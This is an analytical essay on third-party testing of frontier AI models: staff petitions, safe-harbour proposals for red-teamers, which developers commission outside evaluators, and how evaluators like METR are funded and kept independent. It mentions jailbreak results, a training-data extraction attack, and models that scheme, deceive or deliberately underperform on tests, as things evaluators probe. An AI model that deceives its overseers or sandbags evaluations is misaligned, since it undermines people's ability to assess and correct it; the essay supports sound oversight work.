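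Outside testing came up only when politicians took an interest. In July, after complaints about the rushed testing of GPT-4o had reached the press, five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would let government agencies test its next model before release. Within about two weeks, Altman announced in a post that OpenAI was working on an agreement to let the US AI Safety Institute do so. He said in the same post he wanted employees to feel comfortable raising concerns.

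This is the closest link between staff complaints and outside testing in 2024, but it is weak. Anthropic signed a similar agreement that August without a comparable staff revolt, so OpenAI might well have signed without the complaints.

### When the bosses sign the petition

In the next large protest, on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They did not ask for outside testing. The list of signatories that akrolsmir saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 entries, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously.

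A petition puts more pressure on governments and rivals than on a chief executive who has signed it, and Amodei signed the July statement. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed, and Anthropic endorsed it as a company, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman told a podcast that the industry might have to pace development, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) instead described elite researchers leading a revolt at their own companies.

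The statements of September 2026 came closer to demanding outside scrutiny. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the industry had common safety standards. He also wanted commitments like OpenAI's safety framework to become widely mandatory, and suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

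Pachocki's employer, OpenAI, had been lobbying against proposals for mandatory third-party audits. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, on technology companies that say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat such proposals in several states, including Massachusetts. So even a very senior researcher's support for auditors doesn't show what the company will accept.

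Two days after Pachocki's essay, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported parts of what he said. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026), Nolan's report on the resignation, quotes Coxon urging other researchers to "call for different conditions" but mentions no demand for outside testing.

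Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. That makes his warning more credible than one from somebody with shares to protect. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps in its oversight. An outside evaluator could help by noticing when that happens.

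Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September, four days after Coxon's post and during what Nolan, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026), called a media storm. Amodei's stated reasons were the sudden acceleration of AI research and the Hugging Face attack, though a chief executive would be unlikely to admit that a resignation had forced the decision. The plan was probably under way before Coxon left, because four days is a short time in which to decide to let outsiders work inside the company permanently, but his resignation may have affected when Anthropic announced it.

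Staff influenced the plan more slowly. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to pace development, and the idea of "pacing" came from employees. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from three former OpenAI employees (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), says that Jasmine Wang coined the term while at OpenAI and that the July petition made it popular. Employees asked for a way to slow down, and once a company promises to do that, somebody has to check that it has, because rivals won't trust the company's own account.

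Other company leaders quickly backed the call for a slowdown, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. On 18 September more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking every frontier developer to embed evaluators. Its demands about outside scrutiny were the most specific of any public statement that summer and autumn. The signatories wanted each company to have several evaluation organisations, which would control what they write and receive no payment that depends on their findings.

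### The people who deal with the evaluators

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in the autumn of 2026. All three worked on safety, and their careers show how small the field is. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, Wang had led a team at UK AISI, and Korbak was METR's technical contact when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak and colleagues write in their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that the company used to encourage staff to draw on independent safety organisations. They deny leaking to The Information, a technology news site, and say that conduct OpenAI considered normal a month earlier had apparently become grounds for dismissal. They worry that former colleagues are now afraid to work openly with outsiders. This is only their account, and OpenAI may have had reasons that they don't accept.

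If they are right about the effect on colleagues, outside testing could become weaker even if policy stays the same. An evaluator needs employees who will explain an odd result or admit that a test did not measure what it was meant to. A nervous employee can answer all of the evaluator's questions without volunteering anything more. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the firings expose the risk of leaving companies to supervise themselves. However, OpenAI did not withdraw from outside testing, and it announced its embedded pilots that November.

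### Asking for the right to test without permission

Researchers outside the companies have also pushed developers to accept scrutiny. Anyone can test a public model, but a developer's terms of use may forbid the attacks a good test requires. A researcher who gets past the model's safeguards could lose their account or face a lawsuit.

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary promises in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue people who do research in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts for that research. They also argue that a company should not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their terms at the time, because it could promise protection and then decide that a researcher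 whose findings embarrassed it didn't qualify.

More than 350 people eventually signed an open letter supporting the idea, including the computer scientist Percy Liang, the journalist Julia Angwin and the former Member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. They addressed it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the image-generation company Midjourney.

Longpre and a larger group returned to the subject in March 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers had found that GPT-3.5 would output pieces of its training data, including personal details, if a user told it to repeat one word endlessly. A single flaw can affect several companies' models, but researchers had no standard way to report flaws or warn the other developers. The group proposed a common report form, disclosure programmes with legal protection for people who report flaws, and a shared centre to distribute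 the reports.

No leading developer appears to have adopted both safe harbours in full. Developers have been more willing to expand programmes they control. In August 2024, for example, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, but participants had to apply. The EU's Code of Practice, which bans retaliation, comes closer to what Longpre and colleagues wanted. The campaign asked developers to give up control over who tests models that are already public. Developers have been much more willing to invite a few evaluators in before release than to protect everyone who tests a model afterwards.

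### Does testing help with hiring?

If outside testing attracted good researchers, developers would have a commercial reason to pay for it even if customers never noticed. Amodei says that Anthropic's safety practices attract researchers in this way. A 2025 report by the venture capital firm SignalFire gives some support for this, finding that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. But engineers may also have moved because Anthropic was growing quickly and its shares were rising in value. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and later left Anthropic too.

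Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, in which 98% agreed that leading developers should test for dangerous capabilities. The same share supported third-party audits of models. But agreeing with a survey question is easy, and the respondents did not have to say whether they would turn down a job over the issue. There is little public evidence that outside testing itself helps developers recruit, and most of it is Amodei's own account.

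Hiring could also be a reason to refuse access. If safety researchers can study the best models only as employees, more of them may apply for jobs. A developer might therefore withhold what independent researchers most want, such as permission to fine-tune a model, a version that doesn't refuse requests, or access to its internal activations.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about the safety practices of AI companies, reports this argument in *Labs should give deeper model access to independent safety researchers* but doubts that the effect is real or more than trivial. He doesn't explain why. He suggests that companies also refuse access because they don't want headlines about researchers making their models do frightening things. His post is about access for research, not for auditors assessing a particular model.

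There are good reasons to share his doubt. If OpenAI restricts access, it bears all the drawbacks, but some of the researchers it shuts out may join Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Outside organisations also train people whom developers later hire, as Apollo and UK AISI did with Balesni and Wang. And in 2023 Anthropic spent engineering time on letting ARC fine-tune its models, which would be odd if it wanted to make outside research impractical.

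### Starting, deepening and keeping it

Staff pressure doesn't explain how outside testing began. OpenAI shared GPT-2 with researchers in 2019 and recruited experts to test GPT-4 in 2022, well before the public resignations. Some employees surely argued for those tests, but as part of their jobs and not against the company's wishes.

It is also unclear whether staff would stop a company from abandoning outside testing. When testing declined after mid-2023, no employees are known to have resigned or published a letter over it. A company that openly expelled its evaluators today would probably face a much stronger reaction, because many employees have now signed a public statement about risk. But employees would find it much harder to organise a protest against gradual cuts, such as giving evaluators a little less time or a slightly older checkpoint.

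Employees probably matter most to how deep the testing goes. They decide how much help an evaluator gets, and they have a professional reason to want detailed results. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that researchers at AI companies read their rivals' system cards and risk reports to learn how others train and monitor their models, but seldom find enough detail to copy what works. She thinks the recent enthusiasm for verifying companies' safety claims is premature because most of those claims are too vague to check. She thinks evaluators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. Company researchers would be among the main users of that evidence, so they have a reason to argue for keeping it when lawyers want it removed.

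## Which developers test little or decline, and what does that show?

If developers used outside testers mainly because they feared regulation, companies facing the same laws should use them about equally. But it isn't easy to tell which companies use them.

Drawing on the companies' public statements, Zach Stein-Perlman reported in May 2024, in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, that METR did not routinely examine new models before release, though many people in AI safety thought it did. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. He described external testing at both OpenAI and Anthropic as "Currently nothing". The only recent exception he found was Google DeepMind, which had given unnamed outside groups, apparently including UK AISI, early access to Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro.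 These groups could not fine-tune either model or use a version without safety training.

Stein-Perlman counted only dangerous-capability evaluations by specialist organisations. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reported external red teaming, but he excluded it because a red teamer typically spends about 10 hours trying whatever seems promising, while evaluators run standard tests that they may have spent 10,000 hours developing. A looser definition would have made the companies look much better. He also relied on public information, so he would have missed any test that both the developer and the evaluator kept secret.

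OpenAI and Anthropic soon resumed external testing. METR lists no evaluations between March 2023 and August 2024, but since then it has listed 11 reports on work with one or both companies. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and the American and British institutes had tested its o3 model, which came out 11 months after the audit.

Almost any motive could explain the restart. In the summer of 2024, SB 1047 was pending, OpenAI's safety leaders had just resigned, two governments had opened testing institutes, and models were getting better at working on their own. We may learn more from the developers that didn't respond to these pressures.

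### Where the other developers stand

Most of this table comes from the Future of Life Institute's review of evidence up to 3 June 2026. The 2024 entries for Microsoft and Amazon come from Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments.

| Developer | Model | Date of evidence | Outside tests before release | What the developer published about them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | June 2026 | Yes: Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Its own high-level summary |
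| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | Not established | Not established |
| Meta | Muse Spark | June 2026 | Yes: eight firms | Summary of Apollo's findings; the rest not established |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | June 2026 | Not stated | Nothing in the system card |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Not established | Not established |
| Microsoft | All models | December 2024 | No adequate public record; later position not established | Not established since 2024 |
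| Amazon | All models | December 2024 | No adequate public record; later position not established | Not established since 2024 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | June 2026 | No public mention | Nothing found |
| DeepSeek | V4 | June 2026 | No public mention | Nothing found |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max | June 2026 | No public mention | Nothing found |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | June 2026 | No, by its own account | Survey answer only |
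| Moonshot | Kimi models | December 2026 | Not established | Not established |

Only two of these companies have said on record that they commissioned no independent tests of a model. xAI told the Institute this in 2025 about the model in question. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, said that year that it had commissioned tests, but explained that it "intend[ed]" to share its model with organisations it preferred not to name. A year later, it said it had commissioned none for GLM-5. The other companies' silence doesn't prove that they refused external testing.

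Meta has changed the most. Safety researchers complained about how short its documentation for Llama 4 was in 2025. For Muse Spark, it used Scale AI and Handshake AI to test refusals and jailbreaks, Apollo to look for deception, Irregular for cyberattacks, and four firms, including SecureBio and Deloitte, for biological risks. The tests finished before many Meta staff used the model, whereas OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished after broad internal use had begun.

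Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026) and announced the stronger Carbon four weeks later (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent tests for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation, whereas the company had been much less forthcoming the year before.

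### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and soon offered it to all its free users. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, said that Google had already run safety tests but hadn't published a report because the release was "experimental". According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), a Google spokesperson didn't answer when asked whether either government's institute had tested the model.

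Google published its first safety document 22 days after the release, with only a short section on safety tests. On 28 April the company added 17 pages of results, which mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK and addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. It accused the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information* says Google violated the spirit of its promise to report risks by publishing late, but explicitly broke its promise to explain outside involvement by not saying whether governments had taken part. The letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name every outside tester along with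 the dates of the tests.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). It told TIME that those testers included Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that UK AISI had received the model only after the March release. Someone who read only the first statement could easily have assumed that UK AISI tested the model before release.

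Google had therefore used outside testers, and its failure was mainly in disclosure. It has since named the testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was part of what the letter asked for, though other pressures could also explain the decision. PauseAI's British director said the group chose Google partly because DeepMind is based in London, so the amount of criticism a company gets isn't a good measure of how little it tests.

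Google was not alone. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool that February, and published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. A developer can test its flagship models heavily and still treat other releases as exempt.

### xAI and Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, despite Elon Musk's long record of warning about AI, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. Samuel Marks of Anthropic argued that Google and OpenAI had been late with their documents but had at least tested their models and written down what they found. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to suggest that the company had run no dangerous-capability evaluations. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes both and notes that nobody outside could tell who was right.

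An outside evaluator could have settled this argument. Hendrycks was defending tests run by xAI's own staff, and because no one had published a report on them, the public could rely only on his word.

xAI later published its first system card and a risk management framework. Under the framework, it would release a model if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kinds of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. By April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covered malicious use, loss of control, and the model's abilities in weapons, hacking and manipulation. So xAI's documentation improved considerably, whether or not outsiders had any part in the tests.

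### Models that anyone can download

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and others let people download many of their models, so evaluators can test them without permission. METR published its evaluation of DeepSeek-V3 in February 2025, about seven weeks after the model came out, and its evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 in March, about six weeks after. That June it concluded that DeepSeek's newest models could work on their own about as well as the leading models of late 2024.

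CAISI has done the same with three DeepSeek models, running them on its own servers and publishing the results in September 2025. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI was ahead, so an evaluator that doesn't need the developer's permission may still have an interest in the result.

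In some ways, evaluators have better access to a downloadable model than to an unreleased closed one. They can fine-tune a downloaded model, remove its refusals and study its internals, and the developer can't see their tests or edit their report. They may still know little about how the developer made the model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies with downloadable models were more transparent on average, but that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all scored in the bottom half.

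The drawback is that nobody can undo the release of a downloadable model if the tests go badly. When CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI could fix them for every user within a day. DeepSeek can publish a corrected model, but it can't recall the copies people already have, and anyone with a copy can train the safeguards away. So testing before release matters more for a downloadable model than for a closed one of the same ability. Yet DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral are among the developers with no public record of such testing.

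### Why would a developer decline?

Developers rarely explain why they don't use outside testers, so most of the suggested reasons come from other people or from companies that do some testing.

Cost and effort are the most common explanation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico in 2024 that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Stein-Perlman accepted that deep access might be hard to arrange but couldn't see why ordinary online access would be. Someone who said they had worked on Anthropic's 2023 tests with METR later explained that Anthropic was rebuilding its systems at the time and that both organisations kept changing the people in charge.

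Early access also makes leaks more likely. An evaluator could reveal a launch date or a new feature, or show the model misbehaving before the company is ready to respond. Developers want to release quickly, too. When Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to free users, it said it wanted the model "into more people's hands asap", and a few weeks of outside testing would have delayed that.

Some developers doubt that the tests are worth the effort. A reader of Stein-Perlman's audit reported that an employee of one leading company had called external evaluators very slow and said the company's own staff were far better at getting models to perform. The report is secondhand but plausible, since Anthropic's staff also thought in 2023 that they could have helped ARC find more. The complaint is a better argument against relying on outsiders to measure capabilities than against letting them attack safeguards.

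Finally, few developers have to commission external testing. American law doesn't require it, and the Future of Life Institute says no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier risks. Chinese developers must carry out security assessments and register their algorithms with the authorities before offering a service to the public. A Chinese company with no outside evaluator may therefore face more government scrutiny before a launch than an American one, but that scrutiny covers other matters, such as how the company handles content and personal data.

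### Has declining cost them anything?

There is little evidence that any developer has been penalized for skipping outside tests. On 14 July 2025, five days after xAI launched Grok 4, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling it gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Google received bad publicity over Gemini 2.5 Pro but no fine. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, but their concern was data security.

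Anthropic, the developer that lost most, had to withdraw Fable 5 even though two governments had examined it before launch. Officials would probably not have worried about a less capable model, but a rival watching the withdrawal would not have concluded that testing keeps a company out of trouble.

The lack of a penalty for testing little makes several motives look weaker as general explanations. xAI won a government contract that week, which suggests that such contracts don't depend on outside testing. Mistral signed the EU's Code and Meta refused, yet Mistral has no more public testing to show. This weakens the case that the Code drives testing, although Mistral may have reported tests privately or used an exception. Fear of lawsuits also doesn't explain well why some developers test more than others, because xAI can be sued in the same American courts as OpenAI.

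The need for outside expertise fits the pattern better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the most capable models, use many of the specialist evaluators, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral have trailed them in capability. If a model can do little that existing models can't, its developer has less to learn from a specialist, and the few evaluators available have less reason to ask for access. But xAI doesn't fit this explanation if Musk was right to call Grok 4 the smartest AI in the world at its launch, because xAI would then have had as much to learn as any other developer.

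xAI differs from the three leaders more clearly in its staff. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Almost all the names on the first day's list for the July 2026 petition came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which leaves at most 18 for xAI and everyone else. Those four companies are also the ones that named outside evaluators in the Institute's review. Safety researchers may have persuaded them to test, but a chief executive who worries about AI risk might both hire safety researchers and invite evaluators in. Musk has worried about it in public for more than a decade, and that wasn't enough to get Grok 4 a system card.

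## Who decides which evaluators get in, and who pays them?

Developers that use outside testers generally choose them, decide what they will test, and can decline to invite them back. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate", and each member decides when that is.

The scope of a test can matter as much as who runs it. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the access an evaluator gets shapes its whole method. If a developer invites a team to study biological weapons and gives it only ordinary online access, the team will probably learn nothing about whether the model deceives its users, even if nobody asks it to leave that out.

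Anthropic published its criteria for choosing evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Evaluators should have expertise, including an understanding of how tests of frontier models can go wrong. They should also be independent, which means not owning shares in Anthropic or depending on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic also decides who meets them. So far it has named METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

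### The small group that gets early access

| Evaluator | Kind of organisation | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | How much models can do on their own, and whether developers could lose control of them |
| Apollo Research | Research organisation | Scheming, and whether models recognise tests |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Help with biological weapons |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Unwanted behaviour, which it searches for with AI tools |
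| Goodfire | Company | What happens inside a model as it works |
| Irregular | Company | Cyberattacks |
| UK AISI | British government | Cyberattacks, biological risk and the strength of safeguards |
| CAISI (renamed CAISSI in 2026) | US government | Cyberattacks, biological risk and foreign models |

Developers also hire other evaluators, as Meta did with Scale AI and Deloitte for Muse Spark. But they often use the same few, and METR now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. This lets METR compare the two companies, though any blind spot in its methods will affect both assessments. Evaluators can also have ties to a client's rival. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI.

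### Who pays, and what the money does

In the simplest arrangement, the developer pays the evaluator a fee. OpenAI says the fees it pays never depend on the result, which removes the most direct pressure on the evaluator, but an evaluator that depends on fees still wants the next contract. This pressure is weaker for a firm with many clients, but there are only a few frontier developers.

METR takes no fees, but it uses developers' models for free. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR's founder Beth Barnes, writing as elizabethbarnes, listed this among its conflicting incentives. Several developers give METR continuous free access for research even when it isn't evaluating anything for them, so a developer that withdrew this access would disrupt METR's research as well as its evaluations.

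Philanthropy pays for most of METR's work. Donors don't sell AI models, but they have much less money than the companies that do. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each main area of work in 2026. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited recruitment, especially as pay at AI companies was rising rapidly. In the same post, she said METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half its funding. METR has since tightened the rule and, according to its *Why donate?*, can't accept donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction.

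Government institutes are publicly funded, so politicians can cut their budgets but developers cannot, and the White House has gained influence over the American centre. Some private evaluators also receive public money. METR lists UK AISI among its supporters, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical advice on assessing loss of control. This contract is a small part of METR's income, but it means METR advises a regulator of the companies it works with.

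### Anthropic's deal with Accenture

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, the company announced a partnership with Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Its staff will red team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Embedded evaluators are also supposed to be able to watch models during training, follow release decisions and talk directly to employees.

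Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, or 40 times what METR sought for one of its main areas of work. The announcement doesn't specify how much of this Accenture will receive in fees.

Anthropic acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation", and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It will pay for the work directly, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Neither exists yet. Anthropic still has a conflict of interest, although it deserves some credit for admitting it.

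Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt Claude, so its evaluators could hurt their colleagues' sales by reporting that Claude was unsafe.

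Accountants have had this problem. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, but no such rule applies to AI evaluators.

Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion and could survive losing Anthropic as a client. Even if all of Anthropic's $200 million a year went to Accenture, it would be about 0.3% of that revenue. By this measure, Accenture depends on Anthropic less than a small evaluator would. The managers who run the partnership may depend on it much more than the company does.

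### Is METR independent enough?

Two days before the Accenture announcement, the blogger SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, while METR is a small nonprofit that Anthropic can ask to leave and whose staff are socially close to Anthropic's.

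METR has disclosed, in a statement quoted by Gyges, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation had ended. Gyges suggests that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, under which having lived with or dated the people being audited would count as a conflict, but doesn't identify any METR evaluator to whom this applies. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

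Gyges's figure of about 35 METR employees is roughly right. METR's website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team. Gyges thinks only a tiny fraction of them work directly on evaluations. That claim is harder to check because the technical staff also do research, but METR placed six people, about a sixth of its staff, inside Anthropic in October. Anthropic employs thousands, so six people can investigate a few questions well but can't watch the whole company.

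The financial claims are more mixed. METR confirms that it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, though it doesn't publish their value. Gyges also traces METR's money to Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Those relationships are public, but Gyges says the money came through a $10 million grant from a RAND Corporation programme, and admits having no proof that anyone intended it for METR from the start. METR's list of supporters names neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving, although it ends with "many others".

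METR's own list shows a clearer link through grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. He has also warned about the dangers of AI for many years, so he is unlikely to want METR to be lenient with Anthropic. Still, an accounting firm would probably have to treat money from a client's major investor as a conflict of interest.

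Gyges is right that Anthropic can end the arrangement. No American law requires the company to admit METR, and the EU's Code of Practice doesn't require it to use METR in particular.

The essay's evidence does not justify calling the comparison with bank supervisors a "malicious lie" or calling METR complicit for not correcting it. METR had long discouraged people from seeing it as a regulator, and in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* it called its early work on GPT-4 and Claude informal pilots. Amodei made the comparison, and he was also asking governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory.

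The usual reply to complaints about METR's connections is that few other people can do the work. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Candidates from outside that community include the defence contractor Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients, and Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Booz Allen's head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations concentrate on performance and neglect problems such as how often a model writes insecure code. An evaluator from outside the field would be more independent but might not notice when a model was deliberately doing badly on a test.

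### How an evaluator can go soft without being told to

Suppose an evaluator can truthfully write either "we found no evidence of this danger" or "our tests could not rule this danger out". The second would worry readers more. If writing it raises the chance of losing access from 2% to 7%, and the evaluator hopes to do five more assessments of this developer, the evaluator can expect to lose a quarter of an assessment on average. Few readers would notice the milder wording, so the evaluator loses little by choosing it. Such choices could add up over a long report. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer one day has a further reason to be tactful.

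Reports can also get milder even if no evaluator softens its own. If a developer starts with five evaluators and each year replaces the one whose report was most awkward for the developer, it will probably end up with a more lenient group.

The best evidence that auditors skew their reports to suit the companies that hire them comes from pollution auditing. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things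 at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment alone. The effect may also be smaller for AI evaluators, who have more of a public reputation to lose than a local pollution auditor.

There is no comparable experiment in AI, but METR has acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies influenced which unflattering claims it left out of its risk report in early 2026. No evaluator has publicly said that a developer dropped it because of its findings, though an evaluator that hoped to work with the developer again might keep quiet.

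Other evidence suggests that METR is still willing to disagree. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe that July, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could have vetoed an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its feedback on that review led to small changes in the wording and some improvements to the method, but no change to the conclusions.

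OpenAI also invited METR back for an embedded pilot within five months of METR's awkward report on GPT-5.6 Sol. So METR can evidently embarrass a developer to some degree and keep its access. But METR didn't conclude in any of these cases that a model was too dangerous to release, which would test the relationship much more.

### Other ways to choose and pay

The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions would keep the present system but limit the developer's influence by calling for several evaluators and ruling out payment that depends on findings. Having several evaluators makes it harder for a developer to hide bad findings by dropping one, and lets readers see when evaluators disagree. But the developer would still choose the evaluators and could pick several lenient ones.

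With pooled funding, developers would not directly pay the evaluators who test their models. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening its founding members and providing the first money. This could be quick to set up, since the Forum already exists. However, the Forum's members are the companies under evaluation, so someone else would need to decide who gets the grants. Each developer would also still control access to its own models. A developer that refused to pay could benefit from tests and methods that its rivals had funded.

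Accreditation would set a minimum level of competence and independence. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes the work of Averi, an institute that former OpenAI employees founded to set standards for AI audits. Its principles include independence, rigour and continuous monitoring. Some evaluators have already adopted their own rules, as Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) shows, and an accrediting body could check that they follow them. It could also ask whether a firm that sells a developer's products should be evaluating them. Accreditation alone would still let developers choose the most lenient accredited evaluator.

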